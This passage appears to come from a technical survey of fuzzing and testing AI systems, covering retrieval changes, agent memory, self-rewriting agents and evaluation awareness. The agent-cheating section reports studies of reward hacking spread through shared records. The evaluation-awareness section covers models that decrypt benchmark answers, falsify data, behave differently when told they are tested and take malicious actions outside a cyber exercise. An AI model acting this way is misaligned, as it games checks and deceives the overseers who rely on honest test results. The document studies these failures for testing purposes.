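Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, which connects a language model to a collection of documents, such as manuals or financial reports. The software cuts the documents into chunks, finds the chunks most similar to a question, and passes them to the model. Staff often edit and replace the documents, so an answer that was right last month may be out of date.

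Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, tested such a system with 11 types of change, including typing errors, irrelevant sentences, contradictory statements and different chunk boundaries. They used two metamorphic relations, which require an answer to stay the same if the documents still contain the evidence for it and to change to match if the evidence changes. They applied all 11 types to the documents or the search settings, and eight of them also to the text the system had already retrieved. With 300 questions from each of five datasets, this gave 28,500 tests.

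The system broke the expected relation in 4.9–10.2% of tests, depending on the dataset and on where the change was made. In one case, the system was asked what obstacle a runner named Emily had faced in her marathon training, and it correctly answered that she had sprained her ankle. After the chunk boundaries shifted, it answered that she had to balance training with a full-time job, although the document still contained the same words.

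Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and only one retrieval design, which by default passed a single chunk to the model. This made the system unusually sensitive to chunk boundaries, because the model had no other chunk to use. Passing five chunks fixed 32.5% of the failures caused by changes to the documents or search settings. All the repairs they tried, including a stronger model, fixed 43.1% of failures overall.

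Contradictory statements caused the most failures, up to 27.6% on one dataset. But when two documents disagree and nothing shows which is newer, it is not obvious what the system should do. The researchers added a false statement about a yoga studio's new classes and counted it as a failure when the system kept its original answer. In one example from their repair experiment, they also counted it as a failure when a stronger model accepted a false statement about an app. U-Fuzz largely avoids this problem because statements such as "Emma now lives in Seattle" make clear which record is current. A tester who adds conflicting documents should date them or accept an answer that points out the conflict.

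Editing the retrieved text takes less work than editing the documents, since the system doesn't have to index them again. But it is a poor substitute, because on four of the five datasets, only 12–18% of the failures found by either method were found by both.

### Agents that cheat after seeing others cheat

Memory can affect which actions an agent will take as well as what information it has. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

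When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents with an accepted cheat in their record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout.

The teams' instructions, unlike the lone agents', also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents had the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without a record to look at. A fairer comparison is therefore an experiment in which Vaid gave all agents the sentence and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

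| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A tester who ran these models only with an empty record would have seen some cheating but greatly underestimated how common it could become. For gpt-4.1, the cheating rate rose more than ninefold after one entry in the record. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

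Agents can learn how to cheat from a record of earlier attempts, even when those attempts were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A tester who varies only whether earlier work passed would miss this effect.

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first problem also had an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A checkpoint that saved the notes but not the conversation would therefore have lost most of the effect.

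The histories have to be realistic too. When Vaid planted cheats written by other agents, 48 of 84 agents copied them, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. A tester who makes up a history by hand could conclude that an agent is safer than it is. In four other experiments, Vaid planted a real agent's cheat and changed one feature at a time, much as U-Fuzz changes one record.

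All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in real teams. Cheating also didn't always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, it spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

### When the tester cannot copy the state

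A company's service may not let testers copy an agent's memory, in which case U-Fuzz has to replay the conversation history instead.

*InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) does something similar with network messages to test wireless protocols. It runs a whole simulated network inside one program and stores the message sequences it has seen as a tree. It replays the messages that lead to a chosen point, then delivers a mutated message. The simulation uses a fixed random seed so that it behaves identically each time, which this method requires.

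Replaying the same messages to an agent may not recreate the same memory. If the agent has a 1% chance of saving a different note after each of 50 messages, a replay has only about a 60% chance of producing the same notes. The tester can check what was saved through a log or the memory system's own interface. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* advises against asking the agent what it remembers, because the test is supposed to measure how the agent uses its memory. If the tester can't inspect the memory, they can replay the history many times with and without the change being tested, and compare the failure rates.

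Some fuzzers save time by leaving the server running between tests, a technique that *APFuzz* (2026) also describes. But a mutated message may change the server's state, as Siroš and colleagues point out, so later tests may not start from the expected state.

A simpler approach is to treat the whole history as one input. Siroš and colleagues tried this with a basic fuzzer that joins all the messages into one file and mutates it. On two of their three targets, it covered more code than a version of AFLNet in every campaign. The two fuzzers used different fuzzing engines, which may explain part of the difference. InterceptFuzz did significantly better than both on those targets.

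If the tester doesn't reset the agent within a history, the history counts as one test, however many messages it contains. If an agent gets through 100 independent histories of 50 messages without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate per history. Treating the messages as 5,000 separate tests, for a bound of 0.06% per message, would be wrong because one bad note could affect every message after it.

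### How fast the number of histories grows

Even a very fast fuzzer can try every possible history only when the histories are short. With 1,000 possible messages, there are a million sequences of two, which Nyx-Net would take about eight minutes to test at 2,000 a second. All the sequences of three would take almost six days, and all the sequences of four about 16 years. An agent that needs ten seconds per sequence would take almost four months to run all the sequences of two.

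Fuzzers have to choose which states to track. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) reports that SGFuzz, which follows changes in the variables that store a program's state, covered 260 times more sequences of state changes than AFLNet and found 12 new bugs. InterceptFuzz removes redundant states from its tree to keep the tree from growing too large. Redundant states are harder to recognize in an agent's memory, because two conversations with the same content rarely produce identical notes.

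A tester can instead describe histories by a few features that are likely to matter, such as whether the memory contains an outdated address, a deleted fact or an accepted cheat. Vaid's results give this approach some support, since the first accepted cheat had a much larger effect than the next two. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, or about 31,000 runs at 30 runs each, which is feasible for many agents. The tests would still miss any failure that depends on a feature the tester didn't include.

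## Retesting systems that learn or rewrite themselves

Suppose a shop's customer-support agent rewrites its own instructions every night, based on the day's conversations. A tester can check this morning's version before the shop opens, but the result doesn't cover tomorrow's version, which doesn't exist yet. To find out whether future versions are likely to be good, the tester has to test the process that produces them, by giving copies of the agent different conversations to learn from and then testing the resulting versions.

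Testing each new version of a system is easier than testing the process that produces the versions. A saved version doesn't change during testing, and the tester can compare it with an earlier one. Testing the process takes far more computation because every test includes a round of learning.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

A regression is a behaviour that was correct before an update and is wrong after it. Programmers look for regressions with a regression suite, a collection of saved inputs and expected results that they rerun after every change. When a fuzzer finds a bug, they can add the input that triggered it to the suite so that the bug can't return unnoticed.

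A test suite checks only the inputs it contains, while differential fuzzing also generates new inputs and compares how the old and new versions respond. With the shop's agent, it might find that yesterday's version refuses a refund on day 31 and today's version grants it. This is a regression if the shop still allows refunds for only 30 days, but an improvement if the shop has since extended the period to 60 days.

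The comparison doesn't show which of these has happened. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists some tools that help with this in ordinary software. Testora compares a change in behaviour with the programmer's stated purpose and classifies it as intended or unintended. Cleverest writes tests for a particular code change, and ChaCo writes tests for changed code that the existing suite doesn't run. An agent that edits itself can also state a purpose, but the same model writes both the edit and the explanation, so a misunderstanding may appear in both.

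### How an old test result loses its value

If two versions give the same answer to an input, they are either both right or both wrong. The new version can therefore fail only on inputs where the old version also fails or where the two versions differ. This gives an upper bound on its failure rate:

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions differ)

Testers can bound the new version's failure rate without judging any of its answers. If the old version fails on at most one input in 10,000 and the versions differ on at most one in 1,000, the new version fails on at most 11 in 10,000. All three probabilities must refer to inputs from the same random source.

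The possible differences add up over several updates. Suppose the original version passes 30,000 random tests and the agent then updates itself ten times. After each update, the tester runs the latest version and the previous one on 3,000 new random inputs and finds no difference. This gives 11 bounds, any of which could be too low. For all 11 to hold with 95% confidence, each may have at most a 0.05/11 chance of being wrong, so the 3 in the 3/n rule becomes ln(11/0.05), or about 5.4.

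- The original version's failure rate is at most 5.4/30,000, or 0.00018.
- Each update changes at most 5.4/3,000 of the answers, or 0.0018.
- After ten updates, the failure rate is at most 0.00018 + 10 × 0.0018, or about 0.018.

The bound is now a hundred times higher, even though the tester has made as many comparisons as original tests and has seen nothing go wrong. The tester now knows much less about the agent, which may be as good as it was before.

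A tester who keeps a copy of the original version can get a tighter bound by comparing every update directly with that copy. The differences then don't accumulate across updates, and the bound for each of the ten versions is 0.00018 + 0.0018, or about 0.002. This works as long as the original still runs and its answers are still correct.

For the same number of inputs, fresh tests give a tighter bound on the failure rate than comparisons do. Comparing makes sense when it costs much less than judging. Suppose a person charges a dollar to judge one of the tenth version's answers, while a computer can run the tenth and original versions and compare their answers for a cent. For $3,000, the tester can get 3,000 judged answers, which give a bound of 0.001 if all of them pass, or 300,000 comparisons, which give a bound of about 0.00014 if they show no difference. Most of the 0.00014 comes from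 the original version's 30,000 tests.

With language models, the comparison often fails because random sampling makes even two copies of the same version word almost every answer differently. The bound still holds, but it is too close to 1 to be useful. The tester can instead compare decisions, such as whether the agent granted the refund. The bound then covers only wrong decisions and leaves out other failures, such as insulting the customer while making the right decision.

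Intended changes also count toward the bound, so if an update is supposed to change 20% of the answers, the bound can't fall below 20%. The tester can avoid this problem by judging only the answers that changed and counting only the harmful differences. Suppose the versions differ on 600 of 3,000 inputs, and a person finds that all 600 new answers are correct. Then none of the 3,000 inputs showed a harmful difference, and the tester can use the same calculation as before, having judged only 600 answers.

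An update tuned to the tests is more serious, because the tester may not notice anything wrong. The calculation assumes that the test inputs did not influence the update. An agent that has seen the 3,000 inputs may keep its answers to those and get worse on others, so the tester should draw new inputs after the update is final. Greybox fuzzing is good for finding regressions, but because of adaptive bias, a greybox campaign that finds none doesn't give this bound.

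### A regression suite for each skill

Yi and colleagues built regression suites for agents that rewrite their own skills. Such an agent may edit a skill to solve today's task and break an older task that relies on the same skill. Their system, Self-Regression-Test (SRT), decides whether each edit may enter the agent's library. The model's weights stay the same throughout. SRT works as follows:

1. It stores up to 64 past runs for each skill, including successes and failures.
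2. A language model turns these runs into eight tests. Some check the answer, some check how the agent reached it, and some forbid mistakes from the failed runs. The model labels each test as critical or as a warning.
3. When the agent proposes an edit, SRT runs the edited skill on all eight tests and accepts the edit if it passes them all.
4. If the edited skill fails five or more critical tests, SRT rejects the edit at once. Otherwise, it tells the agent what went wrong and allows up to three repairs.
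5. The tests stay the same during the repairs. Every 50 rounds, SRT writes new tests based on runs of the accepted version.

The tests of how the agent reached its answer catch errors that may not show up in the answer itself. In one example, a skill removes duplicate passages from its search results and then ranks the rest. An edit improves the ranking method but accidentally drops the removal step. If the search results contain no duplicates, the answers are as good as before. But a test that requires the removal step fails, and the agent can restore that step while keeping the new ranking method.

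Yi and colleagues tried SRT with four methods of improving skills on three collections of tasks. In all 12 combinations, accuracy on old tasks ended up 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher than without SRT, and accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. The overhead was about 14%. SRT reduced forgetting but didn't stop it. In one combination, accuracy on old tasks fell by 7.3 points over 1,000 rounds with SRT, compared with 18.7 points without it.

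Yi and colleagues estimate that 86% of the old tasks were covered, meaning that they resembled the tests. A covered task got worse after 4% of accepted updates and an uncovered one after 18%, but covered tasks still accounted for 58% of the remaining loss because there were more of them. The researchers also prove that an accepted update can't lower average accuracy by more than the uncovered share of tasks, which here would be 14 percentage points. The proof assumes that every covered task still works if its test passes, and the 4% figure shows that this isn't quite true.

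In a separate check with 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits, SRT missed 11% of the harmful ones and blocked 8% of the harmless ones. It was somewhat less accurate on 150 edits that agents had proposed. It also had more trouble when several skills changed together, catching 71% of the resulting failures in its standard test and only 52% when five skills changed at once. SRT was also weak at judging edits with irreversible effects, because it resets the environment before each test. For example, an edit that makes the agent send every email twice might pass if the tests check only the final message.

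A test suite built from an agent's history can also block fixes to the agent's old mistakes. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs as correct in the histories of 60 skills, SRT blocked 31% of correct fixes. Letting it discard a test that contradicted the known right answer reduced the share to 8%. Outside an experiment, the tester often has no list of right answers, so a person may have to decide whether the edit or the test is wrong. The tests seem to help with this decision. Eighteen graduate students who reviewed edits were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text, and 84.6% of the time when they also saw SRT's tests.

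### Agents that try to predict their own regressions

If an agent could predict what an edit would break, the tester could concentrate on the tasks at risk. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, measured how well an agent does this. Their agent improved the software around a coding model, including its tools, memory and instructions, while the model stayed the same. In each round, the coding model attempted each of 89 tasks at least twice. The agent then studied the results, made its edits, and listed the tasks it expected each edit to fix and those the edit might break. After the next round, the system checked these predictions and undid edits that hadn't worked.

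| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted about half of the fixes but only one in nine regressions. Judging from the figures for random guesses, an average round had about five regressions. The agent also predicted about five per round, but only about one prediction every two rounds was correct.

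The agent's success with fixes is less impressive than the table suggests. The random guesses seem to be drawn from all 89 tasks, including those that already pass every time and so can't be fixed. Since roughly three-quarters of attempts succeeded, guessing only among the failing tasks would probably raise the precision to two to four times the 6.5% baseline. Some of the regressions may also have been unpredictable. If a task succeeds half the time and the model attempts it twice per round, it has a 1 in 16 chance of passing both attempts in one round and failing both in the next, even if nothing changes. Still, a tester who reran only the tasks that the agent flagged as at risk would have missed most of the regressions.

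Edits can also interfere with each other. On the 30 hardest tasks, the original software succeeded 51.7% of the time. Adding only the agent's new memory raised this to 63.3%, but making all the edits raised it to only 53.3%. The tester therefore has to check the final combination, even if every edit has passed its own tests.

Regressions like these are common. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied four self-improvement methods to two agents, separately on banking and coding tasks, which produced 16 improved agents. Every improved agent solved some tasks that its original never solved in eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at some tasks that its original had solved. In one case, the agent gained 13 banking tasks and lost ten while its average success rate on banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed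 the losses.

Some of the losses must be due to chance. If an agent solves a task in 10% of attempts, there is a 25% chance that it succeeds at least once in one set of eight attempts and never in the next. Still, the losses are a reason to report gained and lost tasks separately, and to retest the lost ones before attributing the losses to the update.

Rejecting any update that causes more than a few regressions can hold back a system's improvement. Wang and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a new version only if its average score rose and its regressions stayed small. The versions accepted under this stricter rule included the best available one in six of 16 cases, compared with 15 under the original rules. The comparison somewhat favours the original rules, because they often kept more versions.

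### Varying what the system learns from

A fuzzer can test the learning process by treating the system's experience as the input. It can reorder experiences, replace some of them, add irrelevant ones, or alter the environment in which the system learns. Each test starts from a checkpoint, lets a copy of the system learn under one of these variations, freezes the copy, and runs ordinary tests on it.

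Metamorphic relations can serve as the test oracle. If a shop's agent learns about refunds on Monday and deliveries on Tuesday, swapping the two days shouldn't affect its refund decisions, and neither should adding a day of questions about opening hours.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, a different team from the one behind the coding experiment, used a similar approach on agents that trade in a simulated market. The agents' models are fixed, but the agents can save memories or skills after each learning episode. The researchers prepared 1,800 histories of five episodes each, in three forms:

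- **Accumulation.** All five episodes are of the same kind, to test whether the agent can apply what it learned to new cases.
- **Interference.** Two episodes of one kind come before three of other kinds, to test whether the agent forgets the first two.
- **Reversal.** A rule holds for three episodes and changes for the last two, to test whether the agent drops the old rule.

The researchers saved a checkpoint of the agent before the first of five episodes and after each one. They tested read-only copies on separate episodes, so the tests couldn't become part of the agent's experience. For comparison, another agent went through the same five episodes without saving anything.

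Forgetting was uneven. Agents using a method called SkillOpt got worse in 20.8% of the interference tests, slightly less often than the agent that saved nothing, which could get worse only through random variation. But when SkillOpt agents got worse, they lost 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the agent that saved nothing. In the worst tenth of their results, they lost an average of 12.7 points. A tester who tries only five histories has a 59% chance of missing that worst tenth. None of the methods reliably replaced an outdated rule.

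The agents' own checks did little to identify good updates, agreeing with the results on separate episodes only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mainly by accepting fewer updates, and the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. These figures come from one kind of task and very short histories, so they are weak evidence about an agent that has been learning for a year.

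Lin and colleagues also mention that an agent may learn an unsafe rule in one episode and keep following it in later ones. A regression suite built from the agent's own history may not catch this. Suppose the shop's agent learns to skip the identity check because customers then give it better ratings. If the shop counts those conversations as successes, the suite will include examples that skip the check and treat them as correct. Somebody has to write the test for the identity check separately, and the agent's later successes shouldn't be able to remove it.

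### How far a learner can adapt

A learning system can also lose its ability to learn. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes this loss of plasticity from forgetting, in which a system can no longer do something it once could. A regression suite can detect only forgetting, because it tests what the system can do now. To detect a loss of plasticity, the tester has to give the system something new to learn.

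Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, present a tool called AlphaTest that does this for agents whose weights change as they learn. One of its targets is an agent that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In the original environment, the cart has a mass of 1 and the pole a mass of 0.1. AlphaTest makes them heavier and proceeds as follows:

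1. It lets three copies of the trained agent continue learning in the new environment, each with a different random seed.
2. It tests whether each copy has adapted. The standard for solving the original task is an average score of 475, and a copy has adapted if it scores at least 380, which is 20% lower.
3. If most copies have adapted, it returns those copies to the original environment. A copy that scores below 450 there has regressed.
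4. It tries other environments until it finds one where most copies fail to adapt. It then looks for the boundary by trying values halfway between a success and a failure.

In a worked example, no copy adapts to a cart mass of 10 and a pole mass of 4. AlphaTest reduces the cart's mass to 5.5, halfway to its original value. One copy in three adapts, so the test counts as a failure. AlphaTest then reduces the pole's mass to 2.05, and two copies adapt. With a cart mass of 5.5, the boundary between passing and failing therefore lies between pole masses of 2.05 and 4. AlphaTest repeats this search to draw one map of the changes the agent can adapt to and another of the changes that make it forget the original task.

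To save time, AlphaTest assumes that heavier is always harder. If the agent adapts to masses of 4 and 1.6, the tool skips masses of 2 and 0.3. The assumption is plausible for a pole on a cart, but testers would have to check a similar assumption for other systems. The majority rule also uses only three copies, so an agent that adapts 40% of the time has a 35% chance of passing.

The map also depends on how the agent learns. Biagiola and Tonella found that one of their three learning algorithms, at its usual settings, let further training change the agent so much that it couldn't recover its earlier performance. They limited the size of each change, then checked that further training in the original environment did no harm with any of the three algorithms. A developer who changes such a setting after testing needs to make a new map.

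In this small example, training an agent from scratch takes about two minutes. Each copy continues for half as many steps, so three copies take about three minutes. Running three copies at every point on a 20 × 20 map would take about 20 hours, so AlphaTest searches for the boundary and estimates the rest. If each copy's learning run took a day, the full map would require 1,200 days of computation.

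The developer of a large system may be able to carry out only a few complete learning runs. Suppose 20 copies each learn from their own randomly chosen history, and every copy passes its tests. The developer can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of histories produce a failing version. *Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* demonstrates this trade-off between data and confidence on an adaptive program called the Tele-Assistance Service.

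### Tests that change along with the system

A fixed test suite becomes less useful as a system takes on new tasks. In the SRT experiments, a suite that never changed covered 71% of old tasks, compared with 86% for one that SRT renewed every 50 rounds. Renewing the suite after every update raised coverage only to 89% but increased the overhead from 14% to 23.5%.

Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* that tests of an adaptive system must also adapt, because fixed tests may stop covering the system's behaviour as it changes. They call their approach scenario coevolution. In *The scenario coevolution paradigm*, Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) develop it further and illustrate it with an agent that navigates a simple factory. The system and its tests adapt in competition with each other. For example, a test generator might look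 for factory layouts in which the agent gets stuck. The agent would then train on those layouts, and the generator would look for new ones.

Their formal definition of a self-adaptive system requires every version to be at least as capable as the one before. They justify this by imagining that the system can always return to an earlier configuration. The 16 agents that Wang and colleagues tested don't fit this definition well, since all of them lost the ability to do some tasks. Saving the earlier version is easy, but returning to it at the right time also requires a test that detects the loss.

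Some training methods already use a loop much like a greybox fuzzer's. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes one for language models that keeps a collection of problem types, concentrates on those the model can still learn from, and mutates them to make slightly harder ones. The collection resembles a fuzzer's corpus, with learning potential instead of coverage guiding selection. But once the model has trained on a problem, its success on that problem is weak evidence that it can solve others.

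The same applies to any tests that influence which updates are kept. The agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0% on the 89 tasks it had used to choose its edits. On 500 coding tasks from another collection, the edited software scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. The edits also helped other language models on the original 89 tasks, but they seem to have been much less useful for other tasks.

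Changing the tests doesn't automatically solve this problem. Yi and colleagues compared repairs that had to pass the original tests with repairs that had to pass tests written for the edited version. In the first group, 9% of accepted versions caused regressions on separate tasks, compared with 24% in the second. New tests can give a bad edit another chance to pass by luck. If a harmful edit has a 10% chance of passing each new set of tests, it has a 34% chance of passing at least one of four sets. Tests written for the edit may also accept whatever the edit does.

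The tests should stay fixed while the agent repairs an edit and change only between updates. The tester also needs a separate set of inputs that has no influence on training, repairs or the choice of versions. If the tester rejects a version for its results on this set and then reuses the set to test the replacement, the process starts adapting to those inputs too. Drawing a fresh random sample for each final check avoids this, but someone then has to judge the system's answers to the new inputs.

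An agent that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its tests. In the coding experiment, Lin and colleagues let the agent edit only the files in its own workspace. It could read the test results, the program that scored them and the model's settings, but it couldn't change them. Otherwise it could have raised its score by switching off the scoring program or choosing a better model.

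## When the system under test can notice the test

An ordinary program handles a test like any other input unless somebody has written code to detect tests. Volkswagen wrote such code for its diesel cars, which polluted less during official emissions tests than on the road. A capable language model may detect from the conversation that it is being tested and then behave differently, even if nobody designed it to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use.

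A model that suspects it is being tested may follow its rules more carefully than usual, break them because it believes nothing real is at stake, or exploit the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, so its score no longer measured how well it could search.

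### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were tests. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the aim was to get a useful answer or to assess the model. A transcript's score is the share of the model's answers that indicate a test.

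The 12 models gave a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, with ties counted as half (a measure called AUROC). Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

These figures depend heavily on the method. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised the result by up to eight percentage points, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The results also depended on which model wrote the replies in the real conversations. All the models tested judged transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so a comparison that doesn't control for authorship may partly measure writing style.

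A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so developers also count how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model so often suspected a test.

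Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during audits and having a judge rate the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes scores of 6 or more in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% can't be compared with Apollo's 50.6%, because the tests differed and Apollo counted only what the model wrote.

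### How recognition affects behaviour

A tester can't tell from an awareness rate how far to distrust the results. cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic reported only modest effects so far for another model, Claude Sonnet 5.

One way to measure the effect is to run the same test with and without a hint that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a comparison, using a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model cheated in 34% of runs without the hint, and in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring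 agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. A tester who used only deliberate traps might therefore conclude that the model was more honest than it is.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied agents that run into warnings, restrictions or other obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. For example, an agent might mistake a warning for an obstacle it is supposed to overcome.

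Telling the agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. Naming the correct objective and naming a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since that sentence mentioned agent behaviour as well as the test.

A failed test can be ambiguous too. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source projects outside the exercise. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, as it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the result is much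 weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their limits, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little reassurance.

Test awareness also weakens the statistical bounds testers calculate from clean results. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 independent tests but mentions in 506 of them that it may be in a test. If the tester counts only the other 494, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. Even that may be too low, because the agent may have recognised some of the 494 as tests without saying so. The scenarios that look least like tests may also be the least likely to provoke a failure.

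### Why fuzzed inputs may stand out

The oddness that makes a fuzzer's inputs useful may also reveal the test to a language model. One question Li and colleagues tried was whether a conversation seemed to have emerged naturally, for example through an informal tone or spontaneous phrasing. For four of the six models whose selections they report, the combination of questions that best separated tests from real use included this one. Messages a program writes from a template will often lack that tone and phrasing.

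The surroundings can reveal a test even when the task is realistic. GPT-5.4 hardly ever classified transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but it did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. A fuzzer may write a plausible refund request but give the agent a database with only three customers, which could reveal the test.

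Real users make typing errors and paste in the wrong text, so a few random character changes probably attract no suspicion, unlike 10,000 characters of noise. The studies of evaluation awareness used benchmarks, audits and ordinary conversations, so it is still a guess that fuzzed inputs are especially easy to recognise. An agent with memory might also notice a thousand nearly identical requests, but restoring a checkpoint before each test prevents this.

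Whether a model recognises a test matters most for behaviour it could choose to show or hide, such as cheating or deception. It matters less for other failures. A malformed file that makes an image library write outside its memory will do so whether or not the model recognises the test. A model that can't work out whether 31 days is more than 30 will probably get that wrong in a recognised test too.

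### Making tests more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may detect a test. The environment may be unrealistic, with tools that return implausible results, or the task may be suspicious. Researchers can measure the effect of the environment alone by having the auditor recreate a harmless conversation from real use. If the model still identifies the conversation as a test, the simulation is probably the cause.

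Testers can make the test environment more realistic. Petri 2.0, for example, rates how realistic each of the auditor's moves is and has the auditor revise those that score too low. Other researchers give the target the same instructions and tools it would have in a real coding product.

A test is harder to disguise when the task itself is suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. For a model that has this information, being given such work is good evidence of a test, however convincing the details are.

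Testers can also take a real recorded conversation, remove personal details, cut the conversation off at some point and have the new model write the next part. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares this method with handwritten tests. In traditional alignment tests, signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common as in real traffic. In the simulated deployments, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-traffic rates.

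OpenAI used the method on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. But Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference between it and the simulated runs may be due to Astra itself.

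The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown awareness of the test in its reasoning, the reduction was about the same, 57% instead of 53%. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although unwritten awareness still could.

Replaying recorded conversations covers only situations like those that have already occurred. A fuzzer could use the recordings as seeds and change one detail at a time, which would keep most of the realism. Changing more details can reach more new situations but makes the conversations less like anything a user has done.

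Testers can also check how realistic their tests are without knowing what made the model suspicious. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions a test in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The two rates were consistent except on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. In those cases, Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may help it resist real ones, so a high rate of awareness is not always a fault in the test.

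### Adding noise to the model

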